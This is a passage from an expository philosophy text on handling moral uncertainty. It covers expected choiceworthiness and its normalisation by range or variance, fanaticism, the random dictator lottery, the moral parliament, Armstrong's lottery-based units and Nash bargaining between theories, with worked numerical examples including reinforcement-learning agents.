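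MacAskill and his co-authors reply that some comparisons between moral theories are easy. Utilitarianism and a variant that counts everyone's welfare except Richard Nixon's agree about the value of everyone else's welfare, which gives them a common unit. If Singer is right about poverty, the duty to give is stronger than it is on common-sense morality, while the wrongness of theft stays the same. People also make such comparisons in ordinary speech, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous.

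A sceptic could say that the remark about Laura concerns only rank, because theft has moved from above lying to below it on her list. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the sceptic then can't explain why it seems sensible to avoid eating animals when one is unsure about their rights. That answer won't persuade a sceptic who also rejects such caution, but the Nixon case is harder to dismiss. The argument from arbitrary units would rule out even that comparison, so it proves too much. It is reasonable to conclude that theories with most of their content in common share a unit, while theories as different as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics may not.

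### Giving theories equal say

When theories have interval scales but no common unit, an agent can still choose a unit for each theory by a fixed procedure and then maximise expected choiceworthiness. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory's best option the same top score and its worst option the same bottom score. In the example below, the agent has equal credence in two theories.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2 rescaled |
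|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With the original numbers, C has the highest expected choiceworthiness at 50, followed by B at 49.5 and A at 5. But the size of theory 2's numbers is only a matter of notation. After rescaling, B scores highest at 9, while A and C score 5 each. This makes sense because B is nearly the best option on both theories. The Borda rule would score all three options equally.

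Lockhart defended his rule as a principle of fair competition between theories, like giving every voter one vote. Andrew Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the average option to the best one, or from the average to the worst. He also pointed out that theories, unlike people, can't suffer unfair treatment. MacAskill and colleagues accept this last point against anyone who thinks that equal ranges reveal how theories really compare. But where there is no true comparison, they think it reasonable to look for a procedure that doesn't favour any theory.

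They argue that equal ranges fail even by that standard. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible act saves 10 billion lives and the worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is as wrong as anything can be. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges across all possible options, lying is as bad on the absolutist view as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only one in a hundred million.

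This happens because the absolutist view puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale, while the utilitarian view puts most options close together and only a few at the extremes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore proposed equalising the variance, which measures how widely all of a theory's values spread around their average. For each theory, the agent subtracts the average from each option's value and divides by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). She then weights the results by credence as before. In the example with three options, B scores 0.59 and the others −0.30 each. For Sophie, the rule shrinks the gap between lying and telling the truth on the absolutist view.

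Two arguments single out variance as the measure of equal say, and the first is geometrical. With two options, each theory can be plotted as a point on a graph whose axes show the value it assigns to each option. A theory on the diagonal assigns both options the same value and can't affect the choice, so a theory's distance from the diagonal measures its influence. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the values the theory assigns. The same is true with more options, each of which adds a dimension to the graph. Giving theories equal influence therefore means giving them equal variances.

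The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent will divide her credence among moral theories. Raising her credence in one theory very slightly makes her decisions slightly better by that theory's standards. Cotton-Barratt proved that normalising by variance is the only method that makes this gain the same for every theory. Measuring each theory's gain from a lottery over the theories' favourite options would yield a different unit.

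Equalising variance has another advantage over equalising range. If one can always make the world better by adding more happy people, there is no best option and so no range to equalise, but the variance may still be finite. But splitting an option in two changes the variance and not the range, so a rule that equalises variance must assign sizes to options, as the revised Borda rule does.

Under both methods, a theory on which all options are exactly equal also has no influence, while a theory on which they differ by the tiniest amount has as much influence as any other. Giving theories equal influence in this way may be tolerable when they have no common unit, but it is clearly wrong when they do. Suppose 100 humans are worth 100 on two forms of utilitarianism, one of which also counts animals. Adding 800 animals raises the population's value to 500 on that theory and leaves it at 100 on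 the other. If the ranges have to match, the 500 is scaled down to 100 and the value of the humans falls to 20. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would then have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought.

Most people have some credence in theories of several kinds, and it is not clear how to combine them. A natural procedure is to combine the theories that share a unit, normalise the result against other theories with interval scales, and finally use the Borda rule to bring in theories that only rank the options. MacAskill and his co-authors found a serious fault in this procedure. Suppose an agent has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that only ranks A above B above C. She has 2/9 in a theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a theory with the same unit that scores them 0, 10 and 20. The last two theories together favour C and have more than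 half of her credence, so C wins. If she then gives up the theory that scores A at 20, A wins, even though she has lost confidence in a theory that favours A. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest a solution but are not confident in it.

### How a bad option can change the verdict

An agent who equalises ranges or variances must decide whether to include only the options in front of her or every option that anyone could ever face. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the first approach, because nobody can calculate a theory's variance over all conceivable acts. They add that it works better for theories on which many options are incomparable. But it makes the verdict depend on which other options are available.

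*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is undecided between a form of utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The four applications he has received are for giving cash to poor communities, handing out leaflets that promote veganism, wiping out a local disease that affects mostly humans but also some animals, and looking for a migraine drug by injecting rats with huge numbers of random chemicals.

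| | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease | 15 | 9 |
| Rats | −50 | 0 |

The rat project is worse than the disease project on both theories, so Abdullah will not fund it. It seems obvious that his decision should be the same as if nobody had sent in that application. With equal credence in the two theories, these are the scores:

| | Range, without rats | Range, with rats | Variance, without rats | Variance, with rats |
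|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0.50 | **0.93** | −0.20 | **0.75** |
| Leaflets | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Disease | **0.70** | 0.91 | **0.30** | 0.73 |
| Rats | – | 0.00 | – | −1.36 |

Both methods rank the disease project first until the rat project is added, and then they rank the cash project first. The rat project's value of −50 widens the range of values on the all-species theory, so the disease project's lead over the cash project on that theory falls from half of the range to a fourteenth. The cash project's lead on the other theory stays at a tenth of that theory's range.

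Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the range or variance only from options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those with no available Pareto improvement. This removes the rat project and restores the original verdict, but a bad option on the frontier can still change it. Suppose a fifth applicant's scheme helps people very slightly more than cash, scoring 10.1 on the humans-only theory, but harms animals as much as the rat research would. No other option beats it on the humans-only theory, so it is on the frontier. If it replaces the rat project, cash beats the disease project by 0.92 to 0.91 under equal ranges, and the new scheme scores only 0.50. Using all possible options would stop the verdict from changing with each new application, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the verdict would still depend on which dominated options are in that larger set.

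The problem comes from the procedure for choosing units, not from maximising. The two theories in this example agree about humans and plausibly share a unit. If Abdullah averages the numbers in the first table, the disease project gets 12 and the cash and leaflet projects get 10 each, whether or not the rat project is an option.

### Fanaticism

If theories share a real common unit, a different problem arises, because a theory with enormous stakes can determine what an agent should do even if she thinks it is almost certainly false. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who thinks species is morally irrelevant but is almost sure insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, more than a billion for every human. Even if her credence that they are sentient is only one in a million, the expected number of sentient insects is more than a thousand times the number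 of humans. She therefore spends nearly all her time, money and energy on reducing insect suffering, although she is almost sure that this is worthless.

The problem is worse when the stakes are infinite. In a case from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.9, and has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely bad on that view, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, however small his credence in the view, as long as it is above zero.

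Ross considered either accepting that Doug should not lie or saying that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in an absolutist view. MacAskill and Ord think the second response is overconfident, because philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held absolutist views. The first doesn't work either, because Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong. With infinities on both sides, the sums are undefined and the rule gives no recommendation.

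Their main reply is that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, for instance when someone has a tiny credence that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. Any solution for factual uncertainty should also work for moral uncertainty. Heiyau's case supports them, since whether insects feel anything is at least partly a question of fact. But this only shows that the problem isn't unique to MEC, and it doesn't make her decision look any better.

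They also suggest two ways of limiting the damage in Doug's case. An absolutist view may only rank options, in which case the Borda rule applies and Doug should lie. Or the two theories might agree about how bad a lie is but not about how good it is to save a life. Saving lives would then be infinitely less important on absolutism than on utilitarianism. If Doug's credence in this way of comparing the theories is even 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.0001, he should lie. This is the verdict most people want, but it then depends on a credence even smaller than his credence in absolutism.

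Equalising ranges or variances would limit fanaticism more directly. If every theory has the same range over the options available, a theory with a credence of one in a million has only a millionth of the influence. But the agent then has to ignore real differences in stakes, including those between two forms of utilitarianism that disagree only about animals. And when the range covers all possible options, a theory with a tiny credence can still determine the choice, as in Sophie's case. Bargaining rules resist fanaticism only in some cases.

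Another proposal is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter. Nick Beckstead, later with Teruji Thomas, showed that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a serious drawback. Suppose someone can save one life for certain, and can then make a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the number of lives saved by a million but cuts the chance of success by 1% of its current value. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 of them she has given up a certain rescue for a chance of about two in a billion of saving an unimaginable number of people.

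There are only three ways to respond. The first is to adopt a reckless theory, on which the last gamble is better than the certain rescue. The second is to adopt a timid theory, on which at least one swap is not worth making, even though it would vastly increase what one could achieve and only slightly reduce the chance of achieving it. An upper limit on value makes a theory timid once the number of lives is close to the limit. It also makes present decisions depend strangely on how much good there has been in the past. The third is to deny transitivity, the principle that whatever is better than an option is also better than everything that option beats. Someone who does this can say that every swap is an improvement but the whole series is not. But her circular preferences expose her to the same value pump as Jason with his three job candidates.

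None of these responses is comfortable. Applying MEC without limits leads to recklessness, as it does in Heiyau's case. Her case alone is not a decisive reason to give up the rule, because any replacement would be timid or intransitive.

### What happened when researchers programmed the rules

Programmers have to specify details that a philosophical example can leave open. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple software agents by trial and error on versions of the trolley problem set on a small grid. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. The two moral theories were a utilitarian one, which counted all harm equally, and a duty-based one, which counted only harm that the agent caused.

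If the theories had shared a scale, the agent could have learned to maximise the credence-weighted sum. Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that the theories shared one, so they equalised the theories' variances. An agent that makes a series of decisions has no single set of options, so they averaged each theory's variance over all the situations that the agent would meet. This is a compromise between using only the present options and using all possible ones.

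In the basic version, the agent could divert the trolley onto a track with one person on it. Under the variance rule, it did so more readily when more people were in the trolley's path. In another version, it could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism ranked pushing highest, and the duty-based theory ranked doing nothing highest. When the agent's credences in the two theories were close, it chose to divert the trolley, which neither theory ranked highest.

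The rule failed when Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" option that would harm a huge number of people.

| | Utilitarian | Duty-based |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing (X people on the track) | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, but in many situations it stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing. The reason is the same as in Abdullah's case. Doomsday stretches the utilitarian scale more than the duty-based one, so utilitarianism has less influence over the remaining choice. For a single decision with five people on the track, adding doomsday raises the credence utilitarianism needs to prevail from 0.5 to about 0.89. The agent's new preference for doing nothing therefore has nothing to do with the merits of inaction. Removing doomsday from the calculation would fix this example, but Ecoffet and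 Lehman could not see how to extend this to more complicated ones.

Ecoffet and Lehman also tried a method they called Nash voting, in which a separate learning program for each theory cast a limited number of votes to promote the results that theory ranked highly. The doomsday option made no difference to this method. But each program learned to put all its votes on its theory's top option, so the theory with more credence won however little was at stake, and the agent never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley towards two people. The results improved when the programs had to save votes for a later decision with unknown stakes, or were trained without information about which theory they would face. Ecoffet and Lehman concluded that different methods suit different situations, citing Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting method can have all of a short list of attractive features.

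Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, question whether an agent should use the same credences in moral theories for every option. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room holds scarce insulin that many patients may need, and another holds an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with only one fire. It has little computing power, so its predictions about the insulin may be wrong. Szabo and Modgil propose lowering the credence in a theory for any option that the robot can't reliably evaluate on that theory.

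In one version, the robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, under which an agent judges each act by its results, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows rules where they exist and calculates elsewhere. The left room is worth 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism, while under two-level utilitarianism they are worth 4 and 3. Ordinary MEC therefore gives the left room 2.2 and the right room 1.2.

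Szabo and Modgil then multiply the credence by 0.1 wherever the evaluation depends on calculation. The only exception is the two-level theory's evaluation of the right room, which relies on a rule about saving people in danger. Rescaled to add up to 1, the credences are still 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, but about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The left room still scores 2.2 and the right room now scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right even though both theories favour going left.

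This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate the principle under both ways of adjusting credences they consider. They don't regard this as a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit a larger share of women than of men in every department but a smaller share overall, because more women apply to the departments that are hardest to get into.

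The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. Both evaluations of the left room are equally unreliable, so rescaling cancels the adjustment and the left room's score doesn't change. The right room wins only because the theory on which it is worth nothing has lost most of its weight there. If the robot can't predict how much good the insulin will do, it is uncertain about facts, and that uncertainty can be included in the left room's value under each theory. Putting it in the credences instead leads the robot to choose an option that is worse on every theory it considers.

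## Choosing a theory by lottery, and the moral parliament

An agent who doubts that her theories share a unit can avoid comparing them by letting chance decide which one to follow. Under the random dictator rule, she holds a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals her credence in it, then takes the winning theory's top option. The diner would order the steak with probability 0.6 and the lentils with probability 0.4. Julia, the judge, would convict with probability 0.35, call a retrial with probability 0.34 and acquit with probability 0.31.

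The rule uses only each theory's top option, so it works even for theories that only rank options. If ten versions of utilitarianism recommend the same act, the rule gives the same result whether the agent counts them as ten theories or as one, as My Favourite Option does. Adding a near-copy of an option can change the Borda rule's result, but it makes no difference here, because a copy that every theory ranks just below the original is never a theory's top option.

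An advocate for one of the theories would have no reason to misstate what it recommends. Her statement matters only if her theory wins the draw. The agent then does exactly what she named, so naming anything else could only make the result worse by her theory's standards. Few voting methods have this property. Ecoffet and Lehman say the random dictator is the only method involving chance that meets conditions Allan Gibbard published in 1977, which are closely related to Arrow's.

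Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the definition doesn't cover the case where a theory has several top options. No Pork, for example, permits Kira both the linguine and the curry. She could break the tie by drawing another theory.

### What the lottery leaves out

A more serious fault is that an option has no chance at all unless some theory ranks it first. Ecoffet and Lehman give this example:

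| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 99 | 99 |
| C | 100 | 0 |

With equal credences, the lottery has an expected value of 50 on each theory, while B is worth 99 on both. B beats the lottery on both theories whenever the credence in each is between 0.01 and 0.99. Susan's choice about the drug has the same structure. A coin toss between Anne and Charlotte is worth 25 on the view that only human welfare counts and 75 on the other view, while splitting the drug is worth 49 and 98. So the random dictator can lead an agent to a plan that is worse in expectation than another available option on every theory she takes seriously. Showing this requires no common unit between the theories.

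The lottery can also select an option that is wrong according to almost every theory. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.001 in a theory opposed to all technology, which recommends shutting down the internet forever. According to all her other theories, this would be a disaster. A single draw has a one in a thousand chance of selecting the anti-technology theory, but if she makes a new draw for each of 1,000 decisions, the chance that she shuts down the internet at some point is about 63%. Ecoffet and Lehman consider having her draw once and follow the winning theory from then on. They doubt that this would help with software agents, because many teams would each make their own draw, and every later change in credences would require a new one.

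Even a single draw strikes many people as wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless an agent pushes a man named George in front of it. She has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing him and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. Under the lottery there is a 10% chance that she kills George. If she does, the killing is appropriate under the rule, although she is 90% sure that it violates his rights. One of the three philosophers finds it plausible to randomise here, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

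Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that many people who are torn between helping the poor and helping animals want to divide their money. They prefer this to tossing a weighted coin and sending everything to one cause, even if both plans have the same expected value on each moral theory. One could reply that if enough donors tossed coins, the money would be divided anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this reply confuses two problems by using a rule for moral uncertainty to coordinate many donors.

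### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) describes a proposal he worked on with Toby Ord, in which each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom expected that an agent with 10% credence in utilitarianism and 90% in egoism would live mostly selfishly but give some income to research on preventing human extinction, because that matters so much to the utilitarian delegates.

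Newberry and Ord specified the procedure in more detail. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each option then has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, which is called proportional chances voting. If the delegates never negotiated and each voted for their own theory's favourite option, the procedure would be equivalent to the random dictator.

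This rewards compromise. Suppose that 60 delegates represent theory 1 in the table above and 40 represent theory 2. Under majority rule, the 60 can secure C, worth 100 to them, and have no reason to compromise. Under proportional chances voting, if each side votes for its favourite, the majority can expect only 60 and the minority 40. If all the delegates vote for B, both sides get 99. Even a large majority therefore gains by finding an option that the minority also likes.

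A deal is possible even when no single option beats the lottery for everyone. On the diner's menu, with the omelette included, steak, omelette and lentils are worth 2, 1 and 0 if eating meat is fine, and −100, −10 and 0 if it is gravely wrong. Without a deal, the 60 delegates who think eating meat is fine vote for steak and the 40 who think it gravely wrong vote for lentils, which is worth 1.2 to the first group and −60 to the second. The first group would refuse a guaranteed omelette, since it is worth only 1 to them. But if 35 of them and all 40 of their opponents vote for the omelette, and the other 25 stay with steak, the expected values are 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 and 0.25 × (−100) + 0.75 × (−10) = −32.5, so both groups gain.

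Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament finds compromises more readily than MEC does. Suppose option A is worth 100 on one theory and 0 on another, option B is worth 0 and 100, and a compromise is worth 55 on each. If the theories share a unit and the agent's credences are 0.7 and 0.3, MEC favours A, which has an expected value of 70, over the compromise, which has 55. In the parliament, the two sides could agree to cast 60 votes for the compromise and 40 for A. This deal is worth 73 on the first theory and 33 on the second, compared with 70 and 30 without it.

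They also suggest that some kinds of parliament could choose a compromise worth only, say, 45 on each theory, which MEC would not recommend at any credences or exchange rate. Delegates who expect a proportional lottery and judge gambles by their expected value would not agree to that. The lottery between A and B gives the two theories expected values that add up to 100. Giving this compromise any share of the votes lowers that sum, so at least one side would lose.

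The parliament is less vulnerable than MEC to fanaticism, because a theory's number of delegates depends only on the agent's credence in it. Heiyau has a one-in-a-million credence that insects are sentient, so she would give the insects one delegate in a million. That delegate could use all their bargaining power on insects, but would not get more of it by claiming that the stakes were higher.

### Kira's dinner and the limits of trade

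Kira's parliament has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Newberry and Ord reason that 60 delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, 10 strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the lentil curry. They conclude that the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, though they grant that the example gives too little detail for a formal verdict.

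Agreement on the curry seems harder to reach than they suggest. Kira would enjoy it least, so Human Welfare ranks it last, and its 40 delegates would prefer any lottery that gave another dish a chance. A deal on the linguine is easier. Suppose Human Welfare gives the pie, linguine and curry values of 2, 1 and 0, and the No Pork delegates were going to vote for the curry. The lottery's expected value for Human Welfare is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If 15 of its delegates switch from pie to linguine, and all 20 No Pork delegates switch from curry to linguine in return, the linguine has 65 votes. The expected value for Human Welfare rises to 0.25 × 2 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.15, and the chance of pork falls from 0.40 to 0.25. For the curry to win, the Human Welfare delegates would need to get something in return on another decision.

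When there are only two options and nothing else to decide, the delegates have nothing to trade. The diner's delegates would be in this position if the omelette were not on the menu. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone with a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 0.1 that it is seriously wrong. If bargaining starts from the lottery, she is left with the lottery, so she eats meat with a probability of 0.9 however serious the wrong might be.

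Contributors to an online discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, looked for ways around this. One option is to exclude such cases, but people do face isolated decisions of great importance, for instance on their deathbeds. The delegates could instead settle their policy before learning which decisions will come up, or bargain over dummy motions they believe are real. The last two proposals make stakes matter again by giving delegates other things to trade, so the decision about dinner depends on what else is on the agenda.

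Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in whether the parliament should settle decisions separately or together. Suppose it must make two choices, and two theories have equal credence. Getting its preferred option is worth 2 to the first theory on the first choice and 1 on the second, and these values are reversed for the other theory. If the parliament settles each choice separately, each theory's expected total is 1.5. If it settles them together, each theory's delegates can give way on the choice that matters less to them, and both theories get 2. Separate votes can therefore lead to a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another available series. Settling all the decisions of a lifetime together would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about which decisions to put to it.

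### Delegates who are wrong about the rules

The lotteries described so far are real, so they could still select shutting down the internet or killing George. Bostrom avoided this with what he called an extra trick. The delegates bargain and vote believing that each option's chance of being chosen will equal its share of the votes, but the agent takes the option with the most votes. Bostrom's reasons were that the delegates' belief in a lottery prevents a majority from ignoring everyone else, and that not actually holding one spares the agent the drawbacks of randomising. Newberry and Ord adopt the trick. They say that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but that we are free to stipulate that imaginary ones never do.

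Kaczmarek and colleagues, who use the same device in one version of their theory, respond to the worry that it is ad hoc. They argue that a rule for moral uncertainty exists to recommend a definite course of action, which a lottery doesn't do. This is a good reason for the agent to end up with one option, but it doesn't explain why the delegates should bargain under a false belief about how she will choose it.

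The false belief can lead delegates to make a deal that would benefit both sides under a real lottery but leaves one side worse off under the rule that actually applies. The diner's 60 permissive delegates agreed to support the omelette because they expected a 25% chance of steak. The omelette has 75 votes, so the diner orders it, and on their theory it is worth 1. Without the deal, they could have expected 1.2 from a lottery, and under the actual rule they would have had 2, because the steak would have won by 60 votes to 40.

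Tiny groups of delegates may also gain influence by supporting outcomes they could never bring about. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, a theory with a credence of 0.6 assigns 100 to its favourite option and −10,000 to shutting down the internet. Its delegates would think that one vote in a thousand for the shutdown lowered their expected value by about 10, and would make concessions to win that vote over, although the shutdown could never have won. In a comment that the *Polymath-style attack* post reproduces, Bostrom stipulates that delegates do not engage in blackmail, but admits that he has no full definition of it. A ban on blackmail would not obviously help, because a delegate who sincerely wants the shutdown is not making a threat.

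When the delegates cannot make a deal, the trick also brings back the majority rule that Bostrom wanted to avoid. If steak and lentils are the only options, the diner orders steak because it has 60 votes, whatever the stakes. The parliament then gives the same answer as My Favourite Option, which Newberry and Ord themselves criticise for ignoring stakes. But the parliament does give the answer most people want in George's case, where the agent leaves him alone by 90 votes to 10.

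Another difficulty arises when the delegates vote on the parliament itself. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion describes an AI system building a successor that can inherit all or only some of its value systems. Delegates whose value systems would be kept have reason to vote for dropping the rest, and two workshops failed to find a voting rule that reliably prevented this. Another contributor replied that delegates who believed in the lottery might agree in advance never to propose such exclusions, since any of them could be excluded. Some might still refuse to agree if they expected to propose an exclusion first.

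The trick is defensible as a way of searching for compromises. But an agent who follows the parliament cannot justify the result by saying that every theory's delegates would have accepted it if they had known the rules. The search is also loosely specified because, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, Newberry and Ord do not adopt a formal model of bargaining. Newberry and Ord concede that a full account of the parliament may be about as hard to produce as an account of ideal government.

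### Using the lottery to set the scale

Stuart Armstrong, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, neither holds the lottery nor has anyone bargain over it. He returns to maximising a weighted sum and uses the lottery to give each theory a unit. His theories take the form of utility functions, which assign numbers to results, and the agent chooses among policies, or complete plans of action. For each function, he takes the gap between the expected value of its own best policy and the expected value of the random dictator, and divides the function by that gap:

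*Û = U ÷ (expected U of its best policy − expected U of the lottery)*

The agent then multiplies each rescaled function by her credence in the corresponding theory, adds up the results and picks the policy with the highest total. After the rescaling, one unit on any theory is the improvement from the lottery to the policy that is best according to that theory.

In an earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong favoured measuring the gap from a policy chosen at random. He preferred this to equalising the range between the best and worst possible results, because he saw no clear reason why the worst should matter and feared that counting it would invite extortion. But a random policy depends on how one counts options. Suppose an agent acts by typing, and "A" produces one result, "B′" another, and anything else nothing. Random keystrokes would mostly do nothing, and would produce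 A more often than B′ only because A is shorter to type. Adding a duplicate of A would also change the random policy. If A leads to twenty further choices and B to none, it is unclear whether B is one option among twenty-one or one of two. A random policy also includes acts that no theory would recommend.

The random dictator avoids these problems because it contains only the theories' favourites. Abdullah's grant programme, where a hopeless application changed the verdict under equal ranges and equal variances, shows the benefit. With equal credences, the lottery funds the leaflets or the cash project. It is worth 15 if all species count, 5 below the best option, and 5 if only humans count, also 5 below the best. Dividing every value by 5 gives these scores:

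| | All species count | Only humans count | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Leaflets | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Disease | 3 | 1.8 | **2.4** |
| Rats | −10 | 0 | −5.0 |

The disease project wins whether or not anyone proposes the rat research, because no theory ranks it first. But this protection is only partial. The applicant's scheme that scores 10.1 if only humans count and −50 if all species do would rank first on the humans-only theory and so enter the lottery. If it replaces the rat project, the gap on the all-species theory grows from 5 to 35, and cash beats the disease project by 1.13 to 1.11, although the new scheme scores only 0.29.

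A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the random dictator gives no chance to an option that is everyone's second choice. Armstrong replied that this is a fault of the lottery, not of a sum that uses the lottery to set its units. Suppose there are *n* equally credible theories, and each assigns 1 to its favourite option, 0 to the other theories' favourites and ½ to a compromise. The lottery is worth 1/*n* on each theory, so the gap between a theory's favourite and the lottery is always 1 − 1/*n*. Dividing by this gap and weighting each theory by 1/*n* multiplies all the original values by 1/(*n* − 1). Each theory's favourite then scores 1/(*n* − 1), and the compromise scores (*n*/2)/(*n* − 1). With two theories they tie, and with three or more the compromise wins. Any method that treats the theories alike would give the same result, so the example answers the objection but gives no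 reason to prefer Armstrong's method to equalising ranges or variances.

### Counting credence twice

Armstrong points out that when credences are unequal, the method gives too much weight to the more credible theory. Suppose two theories have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and each assigns 1 to its own top option and 0 to the other's. The lottery picks the first theory's top option with probability 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second. The gaps between the top option and the lottery are then 0.1 and 0.9. Each theory's weight in the final sum is its credence divided by its gap, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the first theory and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for the second. The ratio of the weights is 81 to 1, although the ratio of the credences is only 9 to 1. This happens because credence counts twice. A higher credence brings the lottery closer to the theory's top option, which leaves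 a smaller gap to divide by, and the agent then multiplies by credence again.

This can rule out good compromises. Suppose another option is worth 0.95 on the first theory and 0.9 on the second. It beats the first theory's favourite by 9.45 to 9 when the weights are 9 to 1, but loses by 77.85 to 81 when they are 81 to 1. Yet both theories rate it above the lottery, so the delegates in a moral parliament would have reason to vote for it.

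If ten theories have a credence of 0.1 each and nine of them agree, the nine together also outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1. Armstrong considered replacing credences with their square roots. If the agent does this both in the lottery and in the final sum, the ratio in the example with two theories returns to 9 to 1. But the result then depends on how she counts theories. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.95, but if she splits a theory with that credence into two with 0.45 each, their square roots add up to about 1.34. If two theories slowly became identical and she then merged them, their weight would suddenly drop. Armstrong found that all the obvious repairs had problems of this kind, and he was not sure how much the double counting mattered.

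Dividing by the gap also causes trouble when every other theory's top option is among the best options on some theory. The lottery is then already as good as possible on that theory, so the gap is zero and the weight is infinite. Armstrong replies that such a theory only restricts the agent to its best options, and the agent can use the other theories to choose among those. But if the other theories' top options all fall very slightly short of the best on that theory, the gap is tiny, and the theory gets an enormous weight even though almost nothing is at stake on it between those options. Giving theories equal ranges or equal variances has a similar fault.

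The units also depend on when the agent fixes them. Another commenter imagined an agent who sets them while she is unsure how large the universe is and then finds out. She devotes almost all her efforts to total utilitarianism if the universe is larger than she expected, because far more total happiness is at stake, and almost none if it is smaller. Armstrong suggested fixing a separate unit for each possible size, but then a given amount of happiness counts for less in a larger universe. The agent must still decide which facts to hold fixed before she measures how much each theory could gain over the lottery.

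## Bargaining between theories and what happens if they disagree

Newberry and Ord's parliament combines bargaining with voting but leaves the bargaining loosely specified. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and borrow a formal model of bargaining from economics. In their version, a separate bargainer represents each moral theory in which the agent has some credence, and cares only about choiceworthiness according to that theory. The agent does whatever the bargainers agree on.

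The model needs a disagreement point, which is what each bargainer gets if there is no agreement. If a union and a firm cannot agree on wages, for instance, the workers may strike, and the side that would lose less from a strike can hold out for more. The disagreement point therefore affects the result even when the parties do agree.

### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash published the standard solution in 1950. With two parties, it is the option that gives the largest product when their gains over the disagreement point are multiplied. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare an option that gives both parties a gain of 4 with one that gives them gains of 2 and 6. Both pairs of gains add up to 8, but 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12, so the parties settle on the equal gains.

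For moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the agent's credence in the theory:

*N(A) = (CW₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (CWₙ(A) − dₙ)^pₙ*

Here *d₁* is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point on theory 1, and so on. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. Lotteries between options also count as options, and each theory values a lottery at its expected choiceworthiness. The model, like MEC, therefore cannot include theories that judge lotteries differently, such as by their worst possible result.

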